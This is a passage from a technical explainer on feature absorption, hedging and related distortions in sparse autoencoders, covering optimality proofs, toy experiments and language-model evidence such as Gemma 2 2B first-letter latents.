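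Under full absorption, the parent latent does not activate on any input where the parent and child features occur together. Full absorption also causes the opposite error if the child can occur alone. When the child latent's decoder direction is at 45° to the parent direction, the latent adds half of the parent direction to the reconstruction of an input that contains only the child. A classifier that detects the parent direction in the reconstruction could then give a false positive, even though the parent latent is correctly inactive.

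Partial absorption causes more trouble for interventions than for detection. Suppose a researcher sets the parent latent to zero to remove "starts with S" from the reconstruction. On a joint input at 18°, this removes about two thirds of the parent direction. In the run with a varying parent, it removes only about a fifth, even though the latent correctly indicated that the concept was present. Setting the child latent to zero as well would remove the rest, but it would also remove the child feature.

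The original measure by Chanin and colleagues counts absorption only when the main latents for a concept do not fire at all, so it misses partial absorption. They also describe a version that lets those latents fire weakly, up to a chosen limit on their contribution to the concept's direction. They think this version may better estimate the overall level of absorption, but they prefer the stricter one for deciding whether absorption stops a latent from working as a classifier.

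Later benchmarks measure both partial and full absorption. After finding cases that the original measure missed, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) added methods to *SAEBench* for detecting partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the benchmark's "absorption fraction" as a test for parent latents that still fire, but more weakly, when an absorbing child latent fires.

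*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports a fractional score alongside a score for full absorption. An input counts as full absorption only if all the main latents have activations below 0.00000001 and the largest other contributor supplies at least 40 per cent of the concept's direction. In the toy run with a varying parent, only the input with a parent of size 0.75 would meet both conditions. At sizes 1.00 and 0.90, the child latent supplies about 78 and 87 per cent of the parent direction, but the parent latent still adds a small correction, so those inputs would not count as full absorption.

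## A general condition that parent and child latents cannot meet

The δ proof follows one path of solutions, and the thresholds for exceptions compare two codes at a time, so neither rules out some other arrangement that keeps parent and child latents separate without increasing the loss. Dorrell rules this out for the L1 penalty by deriving conditions that every optimal solution must meet. These conditions imply that an optimal solution cannot contain a latent that fires only when another latent fires, unless the two have the same decoder direction. In a strict hierarchy, the wanted parent and child latents are such a pair, because the child fires only when the parent does.

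### Moving activity from one latent to another

Dorrell studies dictionary learning, the older problem on which SAEs are based. Its loss is the same as that of an SAE with an L1 penalty and unit-norm decoders, but it has no encoder. The activations on each input are whatever non-negative values give the lowest loss, as they would be with a perfect encoder. A solution is a local optimum if no small change lowers the loss, and successful training should end at one.

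To test a solution, Dorrell transfers a little activity between latents and checks whether the loss falls. The case of two latents needs only a few lines. Suppose latents 1 and 2 have unit decoder directions d_1 and d_2 at an angle θ. Subtract εz_2 from latent 1's activation on every input, where ε is a small number, and add εd_1 to latent 2's decoder direction. The reconstruction stays the same:

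(z_1 − εz_2)d_1 + z_2(d_2 + εd_1) = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2

The transfer lowers the penalty unless the two latents' decoder directions are identical. Let m_2 be latent 2's average activation over all inputs, including those where it is off. Latent 1's average activation falls by εm_2. Latent 2's decoder vector grows in length by about ε cos θ, which adds εm_2 cos θ to a penalty weighted by decoder length. The net reduction is therefore λεm_2(1 − cos θ).

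Inputs on which latent 2 fires and latent 1 is off block the transfer, because latent 1's activation would have to go below zero. The transfer is still possible if latent 1's activation rises by a constant on every input and the decoder bias removes the excess. That constant is εM, where M is latent 2's highest activation while latent 1 is off. The transfer then lowers the loss only if M is less than m_2(1 − cos θ).

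The reverse transfer, which adds some of latent 2's activity to latent 1, gives a limit on the other side. To combine the two limits, we divide latent 2's activation by its average and subtract 1. This normalised activity is −1 whenever the latent is off and averages zero over the data. For a solution to be a local optimum, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest normalised activity of latent 2 on the inputs where latent 1 is off. The same must hold with the latents' roles swapped.

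With more than two latents, each input where latent 1 is off gives a point whose coordinates are the normalised activities of the other latents. The negated cosines between latent 1's decoder direction and those of the other latents also form a point, which must lie in the convex hull of the activity points, the set of all their weighted averages. With two latents, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest normalised activities of the other latent.

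### Which pairs pass

The table illustrates the test with rates from the four-feature toy experiment. It gives the range of each latent's normalised activity while the other is off, assuming that features have size 1 and shrinkage is negligible.

| Pair of latents | Required value, −cos θ | Child latent, while parent latent is off | Parent latent, while child latent is off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
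| Independent features, separate latents | 0 | −1 to 19 | −1 to 3 | passes |
| Strict hierarchy, separate latents | 0 | −1 only | −1 to 3 | fails |
| Strict hierarchy, full absorption | −0.71 | −1 to 19 | −1 to 4 | passes |

Independent features meet the condition because turning one off does not change the range of the other. In a strict hierarchy, the child latent's normalised value is always −1 while the parent latent is off, so the pair could meet the condition only if cos θ = 1, which would mean that both latents write in the same direction.

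A pair can also fail the condition at the lower end of the interval. If two latents are never off together, each is always above −1 while the other is off, and the solution becomes unstable when their decoder directions are closely aligned. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on independent features, features that were never off together, and correlated features, and varied the angle between the directions. The latents mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted it. None of the three datasets contained a strict hierarchy, so the experiment supports the general condition but does not directly test its application to absorption.

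The failure in the second row matches the start of the δ path. The transfer that lowers the loss makes the same two changes to the latents as Chanin and colleagues' proof, and for perpendicular features it initially reduces the loss by the same amount. The general argument therefore leads to the same first step without requiring a path chosen in advance.

The condition doesn't contain λ, so separate latents are unstable at any positive penalty. It also doesn't require features of fixed strength, so separate latents are still unstable if the parent's strength varies. A local optimum needs at least one input on which the child latent fires while the parent latent is off, so partial absorption can't be a local optimum if the parent latent still fires weakly on every joint input. This fits the toy run with a varying parent, where the parent latent switched off on joint inputs with a weak parent.

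### Absorption as a set of exclusive categories

Full absorption meets the condition because the two latents no longer fire together. They represent mutually exclusive categories, like "mammal" and "fish", although the underlying features are still nested.

Dorrell gives an exact test for categories of this kind. Let q_j be the share of inputs in category j, and suppose that some inputs belong to no category. The solution with one latent per category meets the condition if and only if, for every latent k:

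Σ q_j(1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1, summed over all j other than k

If the cosine between every two decoder directions is at least zero, the sum is at most the total share of the other categories. That share is always below 1, so the categories meet the condition. For the absorbed pair in the toy experiment, the two sums are about 0.015 and 0.059.

The same test applies to a parent with many children. Suppose the parent is "starts with S", and the latents for "short", "snake" and "sun" have all absorbed it. Each one's decoder direction is f_P plus a child feature, so any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.71 with the parent latent. The sums stay below 1 for any number of children, as long as a token can be only one word. The parent latent now means "starts with S and is none of the absorbed words". The objective does not distinguish this from any other category. It looks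 like a general concept with arbitrary exceptions only because the latent's decoder direction is still f_P.

Exclusive categories can fail the condition when their directions are opposed. If every other latent points exactly opposite to latent k, each term in the sum doubles, and the solution is unstable once the other categories cover more than half of all inputs. They can also fail it if every input belongs to one of them, because exactly one latent is then active on each input and training can shorten the decoder directions by moving what they share into the bias. Neither case is typical of absorption, where the latents share a parent direction and many inputs lack the parent.

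Dorrell also extends the result to data in which several latents can fire together, as long as each sometimes fires alone and some inputs activate none of them. If the decoders are perpendicular, the solution meets the condition when each latent's average activation is small enough compared with its activation when it fires alone. Latents for "algebra" and "geometry" could therefore both be stable even if some texts activate both.

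### What passing the test does not show

The condition is necessary for a local optimum but not sufficient, and a pair of latents can meet it because of a single input. Suppose a child latent fires with strength 1 on 5 per cent of inputs, so its average activation is 0.05. If its decoder is perpendicular to the parent latent's, the pair meets the condition once the child latent reaches 0.05 on one input where the parent latent is off.

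This seems to contradict the near-hierarchy runs, in which absorption persisted although the child occurred alone 5 per cent of the time. But the two-latent test considers only transfers that keep the reconstruction unchanged. Depending on λ, an L1 penalty can also favour a change that causes a small error but lowers the penalty. Dorrell's more general condition allows for such changes, but it is harder to interpret. Both the SAE with a tilt of 18° and a fully absorbed SAE pass the two-latent test, so the test cannot detect absorption. It shows whether a set of latents is compatible with the objective on a given dataset, and Dorrell uses it this way on SAEs for GPT-2.

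In *Dictionary Identification* (2009), Gribonval and Schnass derived a similar condition that is necessary for a local optimum of a closely related L1 problem. A strict version of the condition is also sufficient when there are as many directions as dimensions. They left open whether it is sufficient when there are more directions than dimensions, which is the usual case for an SAE.

The assumption of an ideal encoder matters more for trained SAEs. In Dorrell's formula for the optimal activations, each latent's activation depends on both the input and the other latents' activations, so latents that explain the same part of an input can suppress one another. A standard encoder computes each latent separately in one step. It gives the same result as the formula if all decoder directions are perpendicular, and it can also be enough if no two directions have a positive dot product. At most 2n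 directions in n dimensions can meet this second condition, and many SAEs have far more latents than that.

A ReLU encoder can interfere with the transfer from parent to child. The ideal solution subtracts the child latent's activation from the parent latent, and that activation is exactly zero when the child feature is absent. The encoder can only subtract the child latent's pre-activation, which may be negative on those inputs, and subtracting a negative number makes the parent latent fire too strongly. This problem doesn't arise in the toy model with perpendicular features and no bias, because the pre-activation is zero when the child is absent. With thousands of overlapping features, it could make absorption less exact or increase the loss.

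The instability depends on the L1 penalty. Under an L0 penalty, the first small step along the δ path does not reduce the penalty, so separate latents can be a local optimum even though full absorption has a lower loss. A JumpReLU SAE that absorbs features must reach that solution without moving gradually away from separate latents.

### Absorption as a point where training stops

Tang and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that training can stop at absorption even though better solutions exist. Their analysis covers SAEs and two related designs, transcoders and crosscoders. It relies on biconvexity, which Gorski, Pfeuffer and Klamroth survey in *Biconvex sets and optimization with biconvex functions* (2007). A function of two variables is biconvex if, when either variable is fixed, the function is convex in the other (bowl-shaped, with no separate, higher valleys). Here, the two variables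 are the encoder and decoder weights.

An SAE's loss is not biconvex overall, because changes to the encoder can switch latents on and off. Tang and colleagues therefore divide the possible encoders into regions by activation pattern, meaning which latents each feature activates when it appears alone. They prove that an approximate version of the loss is biconvex within each region. At a partial minimum, changing only the decoder, or only the encoder within its region, cannot lower the loss. Changing both together might, so a partial minimum is not necessarily a local optimum in Dorrell's sense.

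Their explanation of absorption combines two theorems. The first applies to any activation pattern that some encoder can produce, in which each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. If there are at least as many latents as features, a partial minimum with that pattern exists and has a loss above zero. The second theorem is that if a latent responds to all of a parent's sub-concepts, such as a "dog" latent that fires on every breed, another encoder can give one sub-concept its own latent and leave the rest with the original latent.

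The proof of the second theorem constructs this encoder. It scales down the "dog" latent's encoder direction until the latent's response to the breed that activates it least falls below the firing threshold. It then adds a latent whose encoder points along that breed's direction and which stays below the threshold for every other feature. This shows that the absorbed pattern is possible, but not that training favors it or how often it results. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they give no convergence guarantee.

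### Why the theorem describes a different case

In this model, a parent concept is present exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts is, and the activation patterns list only the sub-concepts. For example, "dog" is a group of breed features with no direction of its own, whereas the parent in Chanin and colleagues' proof is a separate feature that can occur alone.

This affects which solution counts as a trap. Suppose four breeds have perpendicular unit directions and equal weight in the loss. A single "dog" latent cannot reproduce four different directions, so its total squared error is 3 even with the best decoder. In the absorbed pattern, where Border Collies have their own latent and the other three breeds share one, the error is 2. With one latent per breed, it is 0. The absorbed pattern therefore has a higher error than four separate latents but a lower one than the single "dog"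 latent that Tang and colleagues present as ideal. By their first theorem, the single-latent solution is itself a partial minimum.

The theorems also don't describe the absorbed toy SAE. If there are at least as many latents as features, and one latent represents two features, at least one other latent must respond to no feature presented alone. Every trap in the first theorem therefore includes an unused latent, but the toy SAE used all four of its latents. When features are presented one at a time, the absorbed parent latent responds only to f_P and the child latent only to f_C. Judged by this activation pattern, the SAE has recovered the features correctly. Its absorption appears only when parent and child occur together.

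The approximate loss covers each feature only in isolation, so it leaves out those inputs. It also weights each feature's error by how often the feature occurs alone, so in a strict hierarchy the child's weight is zero. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also relies on extreme sparsity for a related result. It proves that the true features are optimal for an SAE when almost every input that contains any features contains exactly one and no two feature directions have a positive dot product.

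The approximation is also weak at the sparsity that Tang and colleagues allow. They require each of the n features to be present with probability at most 1/n. At 1/n, their bound on the approximation error equals the largest squared reconstruction error the SAE can make, so it does not constrain the true loss. The bound becomes useful only when inputs contain far fewer than one feature on average.

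Their synthetic test, the Linear Representation Bench, does not meet this requirement. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each present independently on 1 per cent of inputs, so inputs contain 10 features on average. This 1 per cent probability is 10 times the theorem's limit, and the error bound is 100 times the largest squared error. Because the features are independent, the benchmark also has no hierarchy, so it cannot test the explanation of absorption.

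The results do show that training can fail even when the features have no hierarchy. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. With 16,000 latents, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9 per cent of the features, while a ReLU SAE recovered none. Separately, on Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues reached a lower final loss when they reset unused latents during training. Unused latents can evidently leave an SAE with a higher loss than necessary, but neither experiment measured absorption.

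### Optimum or training trap?

For toy SAEs with an L1 penalty, the evidence suggests that absorption is optimal. Dorrell's condition shows that separate latents are not even a local optimum, and the four-feature SAE produced absorption only when one feature implied another. Tang and colleagues' analysis cannot explain why a stronger penalty increased absorption, because their loss contains no penalty.

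Their analysis does help explain why the penalty has so much influence. They prove that reconstruction alone often fails to determine the solution, and that some SAEs reconstruct every feature perfectly without recovering any of the true directions. When solutions have equal reconstruction error, the penalty can determine which has the lowest loss, as it does along the δ path.

However, an optimum matters only if training gets close to it. Plascencia's SAEs learned neither the true features nor merged pairs, which is evidence for training traps, but the traps prevented visible absorption instead of causing it. In a language model, the penalty could favour absorption for most pairs, while unused latents and random initial weights could determine which children absorb the parent and how completely.

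A researcher could test the two explanations by starting a toy SAE at the correct solution, with one latent per feature, and continuing to train it on a strict hierarchy. If absorption is only a local optimum where training gets stuck, the SAE should stay at the correct solution, because it already reconstructs everything. If the L1 penalty makes absorption optimal, the parent latent should immediately begin to activate less on inputs that contain both parent and child. Under an exact L0 penalty, the SAE should stay at the correct solution, at least if the training steps are small.

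The answer also affects which remedies are worth trying. Longer training, more random restarts and resetting unused latents can help an SAE escape a trap. If absorption is the optimum, better training would make it more complete, and researchers would have to change the objective or the architecture to prevent it.

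## How dictionary size changes the result, and distortions that resemble absorption

Most of the calculations so far gave the SAE one latent per feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so a real dictionary is almost certainly the wrong size. An SAE mixes features if it has too few latents, more latents than it needs, or too tight a limit on active latents. These distortions can look like absorption, but they have different causes and don't all respond to changes in sparsity or width in the same way.

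### Too few latents

In feature hedging, an SAE mixes correlated features into one latent because it has too few latents to represent them separately. *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with a single-latent SAE trained on a parent and child that occur in 25 and 5 per cent of inputs, the same rates as in the four-feature toy experiment. The latent represented the parent and some of the child, although ideally it would represent only the parent. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder. In absorption, by contrast, the parent latent's encoder has a negative child component and its decoder has none.

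Reconstruction error alone explains this mixture. Let the latent's unit decoder direction lean from f_P towards f_C by an angle ψ, and let the latent fire at the best strength on each input. The squared error is sin² ψ when the parent occurs alone and 1 − sin 2ψ when both features are present, so the average error is:

q_P sin² ψ + q_PC(1 − sin 2ψ)

For small ψ, the second term falls in proportion to ψ, while the first grows only in proportion to ψ². A latent that points exactly at the parent is therefore never optimal if the child ever occurs. The average error is smallest when tan 2ψ = 2q_PC/q_P. For the rates above, ψ is 13.3° and the child component is 0.24 times as large as the parent component, in line with the trained latent. Tilting the latent toward the child by this angle lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038.

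Raising the L1 penalty does not fix this. The latent already fires on every input that contains the child, so a positive child component in its encoder does not make it fire on any more inputs. *Feature Hedging* also plots the loss for a single latent with identical encoder and decoder directions, and finds the minimum in the same place whether the L1 coefficient is 0 or 0.1. By the formula above, a λ of 0.1 would move the best angle less than 0.2° towards the child at the rates used in those plots.

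Three more single-latent runs used features without a strict hierarchy. The first feature again appeared in 25 per cent of inputs.

| Relation | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | When the first is absent | Second feature's component in the latent | Effect of a higher L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | 20% | 0% | positive | does not remove it |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | positive | removes it |
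| Independence | 20% | 20% | none | nothing to remove |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | negative | does not remove it |

The decoder bias helps explain the signs. In the run with independent features, the bias learned the second feature at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average. The latent can't improve on this by adding or subtracting the second feature, because that feature is just as common when the latent fires as when it doesn't. When the features are correlated, the latent can improve on the bias by adding some of the second feature if it is more common than average when the latent fires, or subtracting some if it is less common.

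The L1 penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated, because the second feature then sometimes occurs alone. A latent with a positive component along the second feature would also fire on those inputs, which increases the penalty. Hedging appeared at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1. When the SAE had two latents instead of one, it recovered both features at the lower coefficient, whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the shortage of latents caused the hedging.

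To measure hedging in language models, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training it alongside an unextended copy. It then measures how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones and subtracts their movement along random directions. It uses the decoder because when a new child latent absorbs a parent feature, the parent latent's encoder changes but its decoder does not. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

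In a case study, a single added latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that these links use. The two latents resemble the parent and child in the toy example, since "rel" also appears in links to other kinds of file.

Dorrell reaches a related conclusion from the L1 objective. His condition limits which features an optimal dictionary can leave out of the reconstruction. Take a missing feature with direction u, subtract its average activity and divide by its variance. At an optimum, the negated cosine between u and a latent's decoder direction must lie within λ times the range of these values on inputs where the latent is off. (Dorrell's λ is half the one used elsewhere here.)

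Suppose the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent. The dog latent is on whenever a labrador occurs, so the range shrinks to a single point. If "labrador" has size 1 and appears in a share c of inputs, that point is −1/(1 − c), and the cosine must equal λ/(1 − c). A missing direction perpendicular to the dog latent has a cosine of 0, so it fails the condition at any positive penalty. Dorrell concludes that the dog latent must take up the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. If labradors also occurred without dogs, the range would extend above zero, and the dictionary could leave out a perpendicular labrador direction.

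The required cosine approaches zero as λ does, so this condition alone rules out little when the penalty is weak. Hedging persists with a weak penalty because the error calculation above does not depend on a penalty.

### Spare latents

An SAE with more latents than features can merge features that have no hierarchy or correlation. *Broken Latents* reports an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features, each present in 20 per cent of inputs. The features were perpendicular and had size 1, so four latents would have been enough. The SAE learned a latent for each feature, but also a duplicate of one of those latents and a latent for the combination of two features. The other two latents never fired. When both of the combined features were present, the combination latent fired and their individual latents did not.

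Independent features resisted absorption in the earlier control run because the child's latent also had to reconstruct inputs where the child occurred alone. A spare latent removes that conflict because it can output f_A + f_B when both features are present, leaving the original latents to handle each feature alone. The reconstruction stays exact, and with unit-norm decoders the L1 penalty falls by 0.586 on each input that contains the pair. Two independent features at these rates occur together on 4 per cent of inputs, so one combination latent saves about 3 per cent of the total penalty.

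Till predicted this mixture. It needs an encoder like the one in the replies to Till's post, where each individual latent has a negative component along the other feature.

Two of the SAE's latents remained unused, although using one for the combination of the other two features would have lowered the loss further. Spare latents make merging worthwhile, but training may not find every useful combination.

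*Broken Latents* repeated the experiment with tied weights, which give each latent the same encoder and decoder direction. This SAE recovered the four features and left the other four latents unused. With tied weights, the negative encoder components that keep the individual latents off would also appear in the decoder and worsen the reconstruction.

### One latent for every direction in the data

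Dorrell considers the limit of this process. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a new latent that points at the input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore needs at most one active latent per input. Inputs that differ only in strength lie on the same ray from the decoder bias, so they can share a latent.

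Four independent features of fixed size can form 15 non-zero combinations, each on its own ray, so the SAE with eight latents was still well short of one latent per combination. In general, n such features form 2ⁿ − 1 rays. A parent and child in a strict hierarchy form only two, f_P and f_P + f_C, and a chain of three levels forms three. Because these hierarchies have as many rays as features, an SAE with one latent per feature can give each ray its own latent. This is what happens in full absorption, so absorption needs no spare latents.

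Dorrell also shows that, with λ defined as before, adding a latent can lower the loss only if the reconstruction misses some input by more than λ/2. When an input has its own latent, shrinkage leaves an error of exactly λ/2. When a parent and child have separate latents, both latents shrink on a joint input and the error is √2 × λ/2, so another latent would help. Under full absorption, only one latent shrinks and the error is λ/2, so no extra latent can improve the solution. Dorrell shows that a local optimum is also a global one if no input has an error above λ/2.

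Inputs close enough to the bias need no latent, which lowers the number required. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four latents became active, one for each arm. Language-model activations combine many features at varying strengths, so almost every input has its own direction, and no practical SAE comes near the limit. The result still explains why feature splitting has no natural end as dictionaries grow.

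### One parent latent in place of several children

Absorption, splitting and combination latents all make an SAE's latents more specific. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which an SAE drops the child latents and keeps only a shared parent direction. In their model, each child adds the shared parent direction v and a child-specific part αr_i, so an input with k children is:

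x = kv + α(r_1 + … + r_k)

A lone parent latent, firing at strength k, reproduces kv but misses k perpendicular child-specific parts of length α, for an error of α²k. It also saves k − 1 active latents compared with one latent per child. The parent-only SAE is therefore cheaper when:

λ(k − 1) > α²k, or λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The boundary falls towards α² as k grows. No boundary exists when only one child occurs at a time, as in the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues used. The two meanings of "absorption" therefore apply under nearly opposite conditions.

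The agreement in all 30 synthetic settings tests only this arithmetic, not what an SAE learns. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues sampled 20,000 inputs, computed the loss of both solutions and recorded the λ at which the parent-only solution had the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more children. The boundary for the most common value of k was within 5.3 per cent of the recorded λ in every setting.

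Trained TopK SAEs matched the boundary in 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept a mixture of parent and child-specific latents. Zhang and colleagues show that under an L0 penalty, such a mixture never beats both pure solutions at the same λ. Under a cap, however, leaving a place unused does not lower the loss. Once an SAE has a parent latent, each remaining place can go to a child-specific latent that removes α² of error.

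Their evidence from Pythia-160m, a small language model, is mixed. They preregistered a test based on which latent fired most strongly for each word in a family, such as the kinds of fruit. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41, which they attribute largely to differences in family size. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions, fixed it before testing it on new word families, and obtained correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers. These SAEs use a fixed cap rather than a penalty, so the correlations do not test the value of the boundary.

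Zhang and colleagues also rule out hedging because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined are closely aligned (median cosine similarity 0.94). But hedging mixes the same features into both directions, so it is compatible with close alignment. A large mismatch might have indicated absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, compare an SAE's L0 with the "true L0" of toy data, the average number of features present in an input. Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature is correlated with each of the other four.

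A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for four of the features each gained a component of the fifth, which was correlated with them. This component had the same sign as the correlation. Without correlation, no mixing occurred. Training at an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution, so a poor starting point can't explain the mixing.

The reason is similar to the one for hedging. Suppose latent i fires on an input where feature f_j is also present, but the cap keeps latent j from firing. If latent i's decoder gains a small amount ε of f_j, the error on this input falls in proportion to ε. On inputs where the change does harm, the error grows only in proportion to ε². Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when the cap is too low.

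Their proof assumes tied weights and no biases. Under those assumptions, a positive ε helps whenever the cap drops one of two features that occur together, whether or not they are correlated. The proof therefore does not explain the negative components or the lack of mixing between uncorrelated features. Both are probably due to the decoder bias, since it can supply part of each feature's average, as it did in the single-latent runs.

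A worked example in the proof connects this distortion to absorption. A parent feature occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with a child feature on another 40 per cent. The child never occurs alone, so the hierarchy is strict. Only one latent can fire per input. Separate latents for the two features give an average error of 0.4. Mixing some of the child into the parent latent lowers the error to 0.154, which is enough for the proof. Full absorption would lower it to zero, but the example does not consider that case.

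In a strict hierarchy, a cap that is too low can therefore produce absorption itself, as it probably did in the earlier BatchTopK toy run.

The effect also undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. On toy data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited two SAEs to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the one with the correct feature directions had an error of 4.88, so the usual comparison would reject the correct dictionary.

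An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. Mistakes learned at too low an L0 were also harder to undo. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

The best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the SAEs were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input, though they still showed hedging. *SynthSAEBench* combines both problems, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave its SAEs too few latents for its features and varied their L0 from 15 to 45. The true L0 of 34 includes all the features, so the best L0 for these narrower SAEs is probably lower.

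The true L0 of a language model is unknown. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, their estimate is about 200 to 250, and classifiers that use a few latents performed best in a similar range. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

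They recommend the measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding an exact one. It also can't separate the causes of mixing. Two child latents that have fully absorbed the same parent have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so absorption raises the average too.

### Telling the distortions apart

In simple cases, a researcher can distinguish hedging from absorption by comparing a latent's encoder with its decoder. When several distortions occur together, the researcher can also retrain the SAE with a different width or sparsity and see which way the mixing changes. In the table, "parent replacement" is what Zhang and colleagues call absorption.

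| Distortion | Cause | Encoder sign | Decoder content | More sparsity | More latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | sparsity pressure, when the child rarely or never occurs alone | parent latent: negative along the child | child latent: child plus parent | increases it | tend to increase it, as more children get latents |
| Hedging | reconstruction error, when the SAE has too few latents | follows the correlation, so positive for a child | same mixture as the encoder | removes it only for positively correlated features without a strict hierarchy | reduce it |
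| Combination latent | sparsity pressure, when the SAE has spare latents | individual latents: negative along the other feature | sum of the features | increases it | allow more combinations |
| Parent replacement | sparsity pressure, when several children occur together | parent latent: positive along the shared direction | shared direction without the child-specific parts | causes it once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1) | do not change the boundary |
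| Too low an L0 | reconstruction error, when the SAE cannot activate enough latents | same as the decoder if weights are tied | main feature plus or minus parts of correlated ones | increases it | do not cure it, and raise the L0 needed |

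## Testing the explanation in language models and under changed training objectives

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test the explanation through its predictions. If sparsity pressure causes absorption, a child latent should supply the parent feature's contribution when the parent latent doesn't fire, and SAEs with fewer active latents should show more absorption. Changing the training objective so that one step of the argument no longer holds should reduce absorption.

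### The "short" latent in Gemma Scope

Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 59 latents active per token. Latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S-words, it fires on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085 also fires on variants such as "SHORT".

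To measure how much of the first-letter concept each latent carries, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter directly from the model's activations. This gave them a "starts with S" direction that doesn't depend on the SAE. Latent 1085's decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so the two latents add similar amounts of the probe direction to the SAE's reconstruction, as predicted for full absorption.

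Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and compared its score for "S" with its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the difference by more than 6, while the effect of any other latent was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, the latent no longer had a significant effect. The effect therefore came from the small "starts with S" component rather than from whatever else the latent represents about "short".

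A low cosine similarity also means that absorption adds little to an L1 penalty. If the probe direction is the parent direction, the parent component is only about 12 per cent as long as the rest of latent 1085's output, and including it makes the whole vector 0.7 per cent longer. With an L1 penalty, absorption would then avoid 94 per cent of the penalty for firing a separate parent latent, compared with 59 per cent when the two features are equally strong. Under Gemma Scope's L0 penalty, absorption avoids the full penalty for one latent regardless of the angle. The 94 per cent is approximate, because even latent 6510 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 with the probe.

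Another experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond one word. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different first letter by zeroing the true letter's latent and activating another letter's latent. The edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a parent latent changes nothing on a token where it is already inactive, but other faults in the latents could produce it too.

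### More sparsity and more latents

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues counted the tokens that met three conditions. The probe detected the token's first letter, the main latents for that letter did not activate, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Absorption was more common in SAEs with a lower L0, and more common with 65,000 latents than with 16,000. There was no clear pattern across layers 0 to 17, the range in which the measure works. The paper also found absorption in L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and in TopK SAEs for Llama, so it is not limited to JumpReLU or to one way of enforcing sparsity.

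The trend with L0 is the most direct evidence from language models that sparsity matters, because absorption increases as the SAEs become sparser. It fits the toy runs in which a stronger L1 penalty turned partial absorption into full absorption. First-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 also tend to have high precision and low recall. Absorption would have this effect, because the parent latent misses some words but is usually right when it fires. Low recall alone would be weak evidence, since a high firing threshold can also keep a latent from firing. The absorption measure is stronger evidence because it requires another latent to carry the missing information.

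However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that when L0 is too low, an SAE also mixes correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. The trend therefore supports sparsity pressure in general as a cause, but it can't separate the effect of penalizing each active latent from the effect of allowing too few. Absorption rates also vary widely between letters.

The increase in absorption with dictionary size also fits the explanation, because a larger dictionary has room for more word-specific latents, each of which can absorb the first-letter feature. Feature hedging, the mixing of features caused by too few latents, should instead decrease as the dictionary grows. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents,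 the matching latent stops firing on "Lily" and "Sue", which now have their own latents.

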